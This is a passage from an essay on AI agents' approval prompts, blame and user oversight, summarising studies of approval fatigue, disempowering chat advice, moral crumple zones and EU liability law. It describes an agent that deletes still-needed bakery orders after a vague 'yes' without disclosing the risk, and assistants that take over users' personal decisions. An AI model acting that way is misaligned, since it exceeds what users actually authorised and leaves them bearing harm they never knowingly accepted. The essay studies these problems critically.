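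Anthropic was arguing for a product change that would replace most of these prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people handle them badly. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, which probably made them less careful than they would be at home. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over the session compares different people and may not reflect fatigue. Testers who click through quickly may be more likely to reach fifty prompts. Even with these reservations, 86% is a high approval rate for an obviously dangerous command.

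Software practitioners describe some of the same habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool, and another described approving almost everything when a deadline was close.

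But about three-quarters of respondents (76.6%) said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. The true level of care is probably lower, because the sample wasn't random and people described their own behaviour. In particular, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the testers' results, although the testers were a different group of people.

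Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. Someone who has clicked "allow" forty times may have decided the agent is trustworthy, or may just want to finish work. If the agent learns from those clicks to stop asking, it has taken over a decision the user never meant to give up.

People without a technical background did better when the prompts described consequences in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these seven.

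That is far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, but the comparison is only suggestive. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts instead of dozens, and more than a third described something the user hadn't requested. The participants also seem to have distinguished between the actions. Of the people asked about every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, while only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. The call counted as overreach because nobody had asked for it, but a traveller could reasonably welcome it, so approving one of the seven wasn't always a mistake.

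Another group of 35 could set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked about actions beyond the task, they approved 66.8%, well above the rate for people who had set no rules. Part of the difference may come from selection, because anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, and some of this group joined after random assignment had ended. Participants in all the groups reported feeling highly in control.

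These people wanted to be asked, and then mostly said yes. An assistant can't conclude from this that they didn't care, because people can want to keep a decision even when they have little attention to give it. But their sense of control is weak evidence that the prompts protected them.

### When the assistant decides too much

Given these figures, it seems right for agents to ask less and decide more about database indexes. Doing the same with a message to an estranged sister could do real damage, and there is some evidence of how often assistants already take over personal decisions.

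Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service. They define a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, or leads them to make value judgements that aren't authentically their own or act against their values. Transcripts rarely show what a person's values are, so they mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. For actions, they rated the potential moderate if the user regularly handed over significant decisions, and severe if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of their life.

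Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would mean 76,000 cases daily.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for health and wellness and under 1% for software development. This fits the contrast between the index and the message, but the difference comes partly from how distortion was measured. The rating scale for actions counts help with technical tasks as no distortion, so an assistant that chose every index in a database would score zero. The low figure for software is poor evidence that assistants' technical decisions are harmless.

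Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found people acting against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 in the sample. In one group of about fifty cases, people had sent messages to romantic interests, family members and former partners that the assistant had drafted or coached, and many then regretted it. Their comments included "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

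These counts are probably underestimates, as Sharma and colleagues point out, because most people who regret a message won't return to the same conversation to say so. The counts also rely on a language model's ratings of the transcripts, which were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. But the scale has only four levels, so that agreement is a fairly weak check on counts of such rare events.

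In most of the conversations with potential for distorted actions, users handed the decision to the assistant. They asked "what should I say?", accepted the script and came back for the next one. Users also seemed to like this, since in a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distorted actions were rated more favorably than average. An assistant therefore can't tell from a user's satisfaction whether it has decided too much.

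Asking an assistant to decide isn't always a problem, either. Sharma and colleagues say that deference isn't harmful in itself. They compare it to a patient's reliance on a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about their own illness. The doctor can therefore override the patient, but whether this power harms the patient depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their own best interest. Similarly, a user who would be happy with any of several restaurants loses nothing by asking the assistant to pick one.

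Returning every personal decision to the user doesn't solve the problem either. If the man asks for help with his message and the assistant keeps replying, "What feels right to you?", he still has no message and has to make all the same decisions. The assistant could instead ask whether he wants to apologise, write a draft based on his answer, and point out any sentence where it had to guess what he felt.

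When an assistant doesn't know whether a decision is the user's, it can compare the two possible mistakes: asking unnecessarily and making a decision that belongs to the user. An unnecessary question about an index wastes a minute of the owner's time, and if she picks the wrong index, someone can replace it. But the man can't withdraw an apology he never meant once his sister has read it, so the assistant should ask him even if it is fairly sure of the answer.

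## Who is responsible once the user has answered?

Suppose the agent working on the bakery's website finds that the database is almost full and asks the owner, "Can I clear out the old orders?" She says yes, and the agent permanently deletes every order placed more than a month ago. By "old" she meant orders that customers had already collected. Forty of the deleted orders were for wedding cakes that the bakery still has to make.

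The agent ran the command, the owner allowed it, the developer released an agent that treats old data as unwanted, and whoever set up the database made no backup. All of them have causal responsibility, which only means they contributed to the result. Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame. Legal responsibility is about whom a court can punish or order to pay, and it doesn't always match moral blame. A manufacturer, for instance, may have to pay for damage from a faulty product even if it took reasonable care.

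The agent itself probably has only causal responsibility. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that moral responsibility requires a capacity for intention, moral understanding and making amends, and that AI systems have none of these. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, points out that the law doesn't treat them as persons either. Any blame or bill for the lost orders therefore goes to the owner or to the people behind the agent, and her "yes" may affect her share.

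### What a "yes" has to involve

Philosophers usually hold that people are morally responsible for what they do only if they knew enough about what they were doing and had control over it. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of these conditions to people who supervise AI systems. Someone overseeing a delivery drone is responsible for a crash only if they understood why the drone was crashing and how to prevent the crash, and also caused or contributed to it.

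The bakery owner knew that the agent would remove some orders, but not that it would remove orders she still had to fill. She would have been at fault for not knowing this if the prompt had said "This will permanently delete 1,200 orders, including 40 that customers haven't collected" and she had clicked "yes" without reading it. But the agent had the collection dates and didn't mention them, and she had no reason to suspect that "old" could include uncollected orders.

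Her control depends on what would have happened if she had said no. If the website would then have stopped taking orders by noon, she would have lost a day's trade by refusing. Moving the old orders to a separate file would have freed the same space without losing anything, but the agent didn't offer that. A person who is offered only a bad option and a worse one has less control over the outcome than someone who is also told about a good one.

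She also needed time to judge. If the question arrived while she was serving a queue of customers, she may have had only a few seconds to consider it, even though the database had enough space to last until closing time.

Her "yes" still counts for something. She did agree to lose the orders that customers had collected, and she can't reasonably blame anyone else if she later wants those back. She is responsible for about as much as she understood, or would have understood if she had taken reasonable care.

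Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because patients have to authorise treatment that their doctors understand much better. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled for a woman with diabetes whose obstetrician hadn't told her about a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was born with severe disabilities. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of a treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A doctor doesn't meet that duty by reciting technical information the patient can't follow, or by getting a signature on a form.

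The comparison has limits, since an assistant doesn't have a doctor's professional duty to a patient, and nobody wants a consultation before every command. A patient also mostly risks her own body, while the couples who ordered the wedding cakes hadn't agreed to anything. But in both cases one side knows about a risk and the other has to give permission, so it makes sense for the side that knows to have the duty to mention it. By that standard, a bare "yes" to "Can I clear out the old orders?" does little to settle who is responsible for the wedding cakes.

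The user's answer can add to her own responsibility without reducing anyone else's. If a business owner ignores a clear warning and an agent permanently deletes her records, she is to blame, but the developer may be too, for building an agent that can do this without making a copy.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people often act as though blaming one person clears the others. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied accidents in which the public blamed an operator who had little control over an automated system. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

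One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. At four in the morning, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. But a relief valve opened and jammed, so cooling water drained out. Backup pipes couldn't replace it, because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

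The operators had no direct reading of the cooling water level either. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Believing there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission later described problems throughout the system, but still said that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

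Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. She objects that the coverage concentrated on them and neglected the designers, who had given them misleading instruments, and the managers, who had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. Like the operators, a user who approves an agent's command is the last person who could have stopped the harm, and has to rely on what the screen shows. With the tampered package that Zhong and colleagues describe, for example, the prompt showed an ordinary build command. Users also have less training than reactor operators, but an approval prompt usually waits for an answer, while the operators had to make sense of several alarms at once.

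Elish's cases don't show how often this happens, and she includes one where it didn't. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer instead of the technician. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after highly publicised accidents, while the causes are still unclear. Most mistakes by AI agents will never reach the news. The user's boss, her customers or the user herself will assign the blame, and nobody may ever investigate the software.

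### What happens when people pass on a decision

Experiments with people show how much blame can shift to whoever is handed a decision. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each group 20 points to share, each worth about three Swiss francs. One student, the dictator, could split the points equally or unequally. The unequal split gave nine points each to the dictator and a second player and one point each to two receivers. The dictator could also pass the choice to the second player, who then had to make it. Afterwards, one receiver could spend a point to take away up to seven points from the others. Bartling and Fischbacher used these deductions to measure how responsible the receivers thought each player was.

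| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the dictator | Points taken from the second player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The dictator chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The dictator passed the choice to the second player, who chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The dictator passed the choice to a die, which picked it | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Passing the decision on saved the dictator about two-thirds of the punishment, even though the dictator could have ensured a fair split. Students playing the dictator seemed to anticipate this, as 56% passed the decision on when receivers could punish, compared with 17% when they couldn't. Passing it on also earned dictators the most, at 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. In a version with ten rounds, receivers kept punishing mainly the second player even as they gained experience, and the share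 of dictators who passed the decision on rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

Even leaving the decision to a die reduced the blame. In the groups that used one, dictators who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.64 points, compared with 2.98 if they left it to the die. Bartling and Fischbacher also describe an experiment by Coffman (2011), in which one player could take money from an intermediary who was supposed to share it with a third person. Players who took all of it, leaving the intermediary with nothing to share and no choice to make, were punished less than players who kept the money from the third person themselves.

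People also hand decisions to others in less artificial settings, at least when they imagine them. *With great power, comes great responsibility* (Steffel, 2016) describes experiments in which people were two or three times as likely to hand over an unappealing choice when it was for someone else as when it was for themselves. In one, participants imagined booking a hotel for themselves or for a boss. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* reports that they more often left the choice to an office manager when it was for the boss, especially if the hotels had two stars instead of five.

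Participants handed over the choice partly to avoid blame, since they did it less often if the boss wouldn't know who had booked. Even then, they handed it over more often than when booking for themselves, so they apparently also wanted to avoid feeling responsible. When all the options were bad, they passed the choice to people who knew no more than they did, as long as those people had the authority to take the blame. They were less willing to hand it over if they would still be officially responsible for the outcome.

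A person who is handed a decision may notice that responsibility is being shifted to them. In a study with 163 participants, Blunden and Steffel (2019) compared people who were asked for advice with people who were asked to make the decision. Those asked to decide were less willing to help the same person again, apparently because they thought that person was shirking responsibility. An assistant might get a similar reaction if it asks the bakery owner to choose an index when it could have asked how her customers look up their orders.

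An assistant that asks its user a question resembles the dictator in that it could have made a good choice itself, but someone else takes the last visible step. The two cases otherwise differ greatly. The second player in Zurich knew exactly what each split would do and gained from the unfair one, so that player deserved some of the punishment. A user who approves a harmful command usually doesn't understand it and is often the main victim. The decision may also have been the user's to make all along, in which case the assistant hasn't handed over any decision of its own.

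Bartling and Fischbacher's measure of responsibility can make the comparison more precise. It looks at how much each person's move raised the probability of the bad outcome, and gives each of them a matching share. This predicted the receivers' punishments better than measures based on the outcome or on the players' intentions. Suppose an agent proposes a dangerous command in a fraction $\pi$ of tasks, and users approve such commands with probability $\beta$. The chance of harm starts at $\pi\beta$, rises to $\beta$ when the agent proposes the command, and reaches 1 when the user approves it. The user's share is then

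$$\frac{1-\beta}{1-\pi\beta}$$

In Anthropic's experiment, the approval rate for an obviously dangerous command was 86%. If $\beta$ is 86% and $\pi$ is 1%, the user's share is about 14% and the proposal's is about 86%. If users approved only 10% of such commands, the user's share would be about 90%. A single click therefore explains less of the harm when people click "yes" more predictably.

Using the measure this way has two problems. It predicts how people punish, which may differ from what anyone deserves, and it would assign less responsibility to careless people wherever carelessness is common. It also assigns responsibility only to people, never to chance, so the result depends on how the agent is classified, which the measure doesn't determine. If the agent counts as something like a die, the user made the only human move and gets all of the responsibility. If the agent's proposals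 count as moves by the company that trained it, the company gets 86%.

None of these experiments had an AI system ask a person to decide, so it is untested whether an assistant's question shifts blame to the user in the same way. Researchers could test this by telling people about the bakery's lost orders, varying whether the agent had asked first and how much it had disclosed, and asking what the owner and the developer should each pay. Hüholt and Szech studied the reverse case, in which people hand decisions to an AI. In their two experiments, with 5,639 participants in total, people facing a real moral decision handed it over significantly more often when they could give it to an AI than to another person.

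### How restricted choices change felt responsibility

Faas and colleagues studied whether people supervising an AI system feel responsible. Their 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos from an autonomous delivery drone, each ending in an emergency. The screen then listed six possible actions, and a simulated AI system greyed out those it classified as unsafe. Participants had seven seconds to choose an available action or reject them all, with six, four, two or one available depending on their group. The system always left the correct action available, except in the last video, where every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

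People with only one available action felt less responsible than every other group. A standard conversion of the test result suggests that the number of options accounted for roughly 36% of the variation in how people ranked on this question. The one-option group also felt they had contributed less to the crash and known less about it, which fits the two conditions of moral responsibility. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly.

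They don't seem to have moved the blame elsewhere. Ratings of the developer's responsibility were the same across the groups. According to the abstract, so were ratings of the AI system's responsibility, but the detailed results show a small difference between the one-option and six-option groups, which accounts for about 4% of the variation by the same conversion.

An approval prompt with the buttons "Allow" and "Deny" looks much like the one-option condition. If the result applies to these prompts, people may click "Allow" without feeling responsible for the consequences, while others later hold them responsible because they clicked. However, rejecting every action in the study did nothing to save the drone, and participants did so in under 2% of decisions. A user who denies a command usually keeps things as they are, so they have more control than the participants had. Users can also take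 longer than seven seconds to decide. The study was also a simulation with no real damage, and none of the participants had much experience with drones.

If two options are enough to make people feel responsible, a designer could create that feeling by adding a second option that the user can't assess, such as a hash index next to a B-tree index. Faas and colleagues warn about such "pseudo-choices" and argue that it is unfair to blame people who face them. In their experiment, the options differed in ways that participants could reason about, but restricting the options improved decisions only when one was left. The researchers therefore ask whether some systems should require a human supervisor at all.

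### The legal position

European Union law regulates human supervision of AI and compensation for damage separately. The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

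These duties don't apply yet. According to the *National Law Review*'s "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. An assistant that books flights or maintains a bakery's website would usually not be high-risk. The Act also doesn't say who has to compensate whom when an overseer approves something harmful.

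The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) does deal with compensation, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A family could claim for photos that an agent destroyed. The bakery owner couldn't use the directive to claim for her orders and would have to rely on her contract or national law.

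Article 13 allows a court to reduce or refuse compensation if the user's own fault contributed to the damage along with the defect. It doesn't allow a reduction for a third person's contribution. If a man carelessly approves a command that deletes his own photos and his sister's, a court could reduce his compensation, but his sister could normally still claim in full from the manufacturer.

The directive doesn't say whether approving a prompt counts as fault, and no court has yet decided a case under it. Its introductory text says a court could reduce the compensation of a person who negligently fails to install an update. But it also says that the foreseeable use of a product includes misuse that isn't unreasonable, such as a user's lapse of concentration. A company that knows its users approve nearly every prompt would find it hard to argue that an inattentive click was unforeseeable. It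 also couldn't avoid liability through terms that make users responsible for whatever they approve, because Article 15 doesn't allow contracts to exclude this liability.

Outside Europe the details differ, but Killoran and Park describe a similar general division: product liability for developers, negligence for organisations that use AI, and contributory negligence for users. Criminal law is less settled because it usually requires intent. Krook considers a user who gives an agent a lawful goal, which the agent pursues by committing a crime. The user didn't intend the crime, the developer couldn't predict it, and the agent can't be guilty, so possibly no one is guilty. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Krook proposes closing the gap partly by holding users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers for public harm and systemic risks.

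### The case for keeping a record of approval

Approvals still matter because a record of them lets both sides establish later what the user authorised an agent to do, just as a bank customer's confirmation shows that the customer authorised a transfer. The record can also protect the user. If the bakery owner had agreed to "archive" the old orders and the agent had deleted them, the record would show that the agent had exceeded her permission. Without such records, it would often be impossible to tell whether an agent had followed its instructions.

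A specific prompt can also narrow Krook's responsibility gap. Users can't foresee everything an agent might do to reach a goal, but they can foresee that it will send the list if they say yes to "May I send the customer list to this marketing company?" It then seems right to hold them responsible for sending it, since adults couldn't authorise anything if their "yes" never counted.

This argument is partly convincing, but authorising an act doesn't mean taking the blame for all its consequences. A patient's signature can prove that she agreed to an operation without proving that the surgeon warned her about the risks. Likewise, a log entry reading "user approved, 8:14" shows that the bakery owner agreed, but not what she agreed to. A fair record would also include the wording of the prompt, the alternatives it offered and the risks the agent had found by then.

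### Who gains when blame moves

An assistant can't be fined or lose its job. People often shift responsibility to avoid such consequences or the feelings that come with them. In *Delegating Decisions*, Steffel and Williams found in eight experiments that people hand over difficult choices because they expect to regret choosing wrongly. We can explain why an assistant asks a question without assuming that it has any such expectation.

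But blame can shift without anyone intending it. The receivers in Zurich knew who had made the choice but not why the dictator had delegated it, and they punished according to who had chosen. If people judge assistants and users in the same way, an assistant that asks a question for ordinary reasons could still leave the user with the blame, and the company behind the assistant would benefit.

Killoran and Park discuss a lawsuit that the families of deceased patients brought against the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023. The families claimed that UnitedHealth had used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care that doctors had approved, despite knowing that the algorithm had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case is still open. The company's defence is a good one if the reviewers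 could see why the algorithm had recommended a denial, were free to overrule it and had time to read the files. If they couldn't do any of that, they were closer to a moral crumple zone.

Killoran and Park worry more about the opposite excuse, that "the algorithm" made the decision, because it also diverts attention from the people who built and deployed the system. Sometimes one party blames the AI and another blames the user for the same event. Killoran and Park cite a *Tom's Hardware* report from February 2026 on outages at Amazon's cloud business. An earlier report had attributed the outages to an AI coding agent, while Amazon attributed them to user error.

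Asking more often doesn't always benefit a company, because users find frequent prompts tiresome. Anthropic has argued for replacing most of its own prompts. A company gains most from an approval that takes the user little effort and reduces what the company might have to pay. Participants in Steffel's experiments handed fewer decisions to others when they knew they would still be officially responsible, and companies might react in the same way. If an approval did nothing to reduce a company's liability, the company would have no legal reason to ask for it, and the prompts it kept would more likely be ones that help the user decide.

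## Do people check an answer less carefully after being asked questions?

If users are responsible for what they would have noticed with reasonable care, it matters whether an assistant's questions make them less careful. Zheng and colleagues, whose participants liked clarifying questions, also measured how closely they read the answers that followed. People who had answered questions read faster and accepted more answers unchanged, including more that contained a mistake. But the answers also suited them better, so the drop in care is probably smaller than it appears.

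### A smart lock that arrives too late

Each of the 180 participants worked through three everyday decisions from a set of six. In one, they had to choose a smart lock with a keypad, get it installed within a week, and give a neighbour access for eleven daily visits to look after the cat. These requirements stayed on the screen throughout. Each part of the decision also left a preference open, such as whether to fit the lock themselves or pay someone else.

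Half the participants sent a ready-written request and got an answer straight away. For the other half, the assistant first asked about two of the three open preferences. Both groups then read an answer of about 200 words, with one paragraph for each part of the decision. In two of each participant's three decisions, one paragraph broke a requirement. For example, a participant who had chosen to fit the lock herself might read that she could do so for free, but that the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. That plan fits her preference but misses the deadline.

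When the assistant hadn't asked about a preference, it picked one of the two options at random. Participants then either marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote what they would ask for, or said they would use the answer as it was. The instructions were to compare each answer with the requirements, and they never mentioned errors.

People who had answered questions averaged 55.0 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 80.7 seconds for the other group. They accepted 60% of all answers unchanged, compared with 46%, and 52% of faulty answers, compared with 39%. All these differences were statistically significant. The difference in reviewing time was about as large for correct answers (53.3 seconds against 75.5), so mistakes in the answers don't explain it.

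People who had answered questions also accepted more of the correct answers, 76% compared with 61%. They were about as good as the other group at telling correct answers from faulty ones. They accepted correct answers 24 percentage points more often than faulty ones, compared with 22 points for people who weren't asked questions. The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any answer.

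Some of that readiness is a benefit. People who had answered questions requested a different option as a matter of taste after 11% of the assistant's answers, compared with 19% in the other group, so the questions saved them some revisions.

The better fit also inflates the increase in acceptance of faulty answers. Someone who wanted to pay a fitter, but got a plan for fitting the lock herself, might ask for a change without noticing the late bracket. When the answer was faulty, the share of participants who asked for any change was about 13 points lower after questions. The share who named the mistake was 8 points lower (30% against 38%), which could be chance, and the share who asked for something more to their taste was about 7 points lower. Some requests did both, so the two drops don't add up to 13 points, but better fit may account for up to half of the extra acceptance.

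### Where people missed the mistakes

The strongest evidence that questions reduce checking comes from comparing mistakes in different parts of the answer. Each person who answered the assistant's questions saw two faulty answers, one with the mistake in a part the assistant had asked about and one with the mistake in a part it hadn't.

| Response to a faulty answer | No questions | Questions about other parts | Questions about the faulty part |
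| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the whole answer | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Kept the faulty paragraph | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Named the mistake | 38% | 37% | 23% |

The last two columns differ significantly on all three measures. The first two are almost the same, even though people in the second column spent less time reading. They seem to have checked the part nobody had asked about just as well as people who had answered no questions did, and saved time elsewhere.

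People didn't always act on the mistakes they noticed. At the end of the study, the researchers explained each mistake and asked participants whether they had noticed it. People who said they had noticed the specific mistake had still kept the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who had only suspected that something was wrong kept it 90% of the time, about as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). Questions might therefore make people less likely to notice a mistake, or less likely to object to one they only suspect. People's memories of what they had noticed are too unreliable to show which.

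Participants' general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups. Reliance can differ even when trust doesn't, because trust is an attitude and reliance is something people do, a distinction that *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) takes from research on how people work with machines. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people trusted an AI less when a tool showed how well its claims about research papers matched the evidence than when they used an ordinary interface, but their reliance on it didn't change significantly.

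### Why questions might reduce checking

Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first draws on research into how people in conversation ask, answer and acknowledge one another until they feel they understand each other well enough to go on. After an exchange about who will fit the lock, a user may feel that installation is settled, though she still needs to check when the bracket arrives. People who had answered questions did report less need to double-check the assistant's answers (5.1 against 5.7 on a seven-point scale) and fewer requirements to keep track of (4.9 against 5.3).

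This could happen even if the user's general trust in the assistant doesn't change. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes reliance as depending on how likely people think the AI is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. Suppose a late lock would lose the user 100 units, and comparing the answer with her requirements takes effort worth 3. If she thinks there is a 5% chance of a mistake and that she would find it, checking is worth 5, which is more than the effort. If a sensible conversation about installation lowers her estimate to 2%, checking is worth only 2, which is less than the effort. The danger is that her estimate falls more than the real chance of a mistake does. In the experiment, the questions didn't affect that chance at all.

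Some older evidence suggests that the exchange itself affects people. According to *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024), a survey of research on search, people who used voice search had a better experience when the system clarified their query, even when its performance didn't improve. That result is about satisfaction and doesn't show that they checked answers less carefully.

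The second explanation is that the user skims an answer that follows her own choice because nothing in it makes her stop. If she wanted a fitter but reads that she should do the job herself, she will probably reread the answer and may then notice the two weeks.

The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every part the assistant asked about also got a paragraph that matched the user's choice, and every other part got a randomly chosen one. To separate them, researchers could collect everyone's preferences some days in advance, then give some people matching answers without asking anything, and ask others questions but ignore their replies. If matching answers alone reduced checking, the feeling that a matter was settled wouldn't be needed to explain the effect.

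Zheng and colleagues suspect that both contributed. Personalisation would explain much of why the extra acceptance was concentrated in the parts the questions covered, and a sense that the matter was settled would explain why people felt less need to check the answer as a whole. They also consider whether people could simply read faster because the questions had made the options familiar, though familiarity alone wouldn't explain why people kept more of the faulty paragraphs about those parts.

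### How far the result reaches

Participants in the experiment got a small bonus for careful answers, but a mistake wouldn't have left any of them with a door that didn't lock. Real users have more to lose, so they have more reason to check. They also usually know their own requirements better. Someone who needs a lock by Friday because she is leaving on Saturday is less likely to overlook a two-week delay than someone who has just read about the deadline in a list.

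The questions were also better than many that assistants ask. The researchers generated 54 candidates and kept the 18 they rated highest, which participants rated about 8 out of 10 for usefulness. A poor question might make users check the answer more carefully. Every question had two fixed options and every answer was short, so the results may not apply to a long report or an hour-long conversation.

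The experiment tested only one kind of mistake, a broken requirement that people could find by comparing the answer with the list on the screen. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a mistake of this kind, but only one found a statement that contradicted its source. Questions may make little difference to how often people catch contradictions of this sort, because they rarely catch them anyway.

Two-thirds of the answers in the experiment contained a mistake, far more than most people would put up with. Suppose an assistant gets 5% of its answers wrong and people accept answers at the rates in the experiment. For every 100 answers, asking questions would lead people to accept about 14 more correct ones and 0.65 more faulty ones. On that comparison alone, the questions would do more harm than good only if accepting a faulty answer were over 20 times as bad as sending back a correct one. That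 could easily be the case for a medical dose, but probably not for a pair of earbuds. The calculation assumes that people check as carefully when mistakes are rare as they did in the experiment, and they may well check less.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment yet. The difference between faults in covered and uncovered parts is fairly large, but it is based on 90 people, each of whom saw one answer of each kind.

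### How this compares with other advice from AI

People rely heavily on AI advice even when the AI asks no questions first. In one of the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants' reliance on the AI's advice was 83% from the first trial. It fell close to chance (21%) only when people were already very confident in their own answer and also got feedback that the AI was consistently unhelpful. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less when answering medical questions, and did worse. If clarifying questions also reduce checking, they would be adding to an existing habit.

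The effect of questions resembles that of explanations. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarises several studies in which an AI's explanations made people agree with it more often, whether or not it was right. This isn't true of all explanations. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested people on questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. When the AI gave only its prediction, people agreed with 62.5% of its correct predictions and recovered from 27.5% of its wrong ones. With explanations written by a language model, these rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. One possible reason is that readers can see the flaws in an argument about a logic problem. A clarifying question about who will fit the lock doesn't help the user spot a late delivery.

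### Questions that make people think

A question can instead be meant to make people examine a claim. In the smart-lock case, the assistant could give its answer and then ask, "The bracket takes two weeks to arrive. Does that meet your deadline?"

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested questions of this kind. Their 204 participants judged whether statements about divisive subjects were logically valid. Some got no help, some got an AI's explanation, and some got the relevant information as a question. In an example from Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you*, the statement uses one player's stabbing of another after losing a game as evidence that violent video games cause aggression. The AI asks whether one aggressive player means that everyone who plays such games will be aggressive. People who got questions were significantly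 better at recognising flawed statements than either other group. The project's MIT Media Lab page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, adds that the questions increased people's desire to check other sources, whereas clarifying questions made Zheng's participants feel less need to check.

Danry's participants looked for flaws in statements with help from an AI that was always right. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested whether people can catch an AI's own mistakes. Students wrote a short research proposal and then each received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1. Four were sound, and four had deliberate flaws, such as invented references or an irrelevant data source. One group only accepted or rejected each suggestion, while the other also had to write a reason each time. Among the 129 students in these groups, having to give reasons reduced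 acceptance of the flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%. Acceptance of the sound ones rose from 81% to 86%, which could be chance.

The gap between sound and flawed suggestions therefore grew from 16 points to 45. In Zheng's experiment, clarifying questions left the equivalent gap almost unchanged. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that what people are asked to think about matters more than whether they have to answer a question.

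Excluding students who accepted all eight suggestions, the median time for the decisions was about five minutes with written reasons and two minutes without. Many students justified accepting a flawed suggestion with little more than "stronger evidence" or "it's reasonable". The benefit of such help may also disappear once the help stops. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that talking to an AI made people believe less misinformation, but didn't give them a lasting ability to recognise it.

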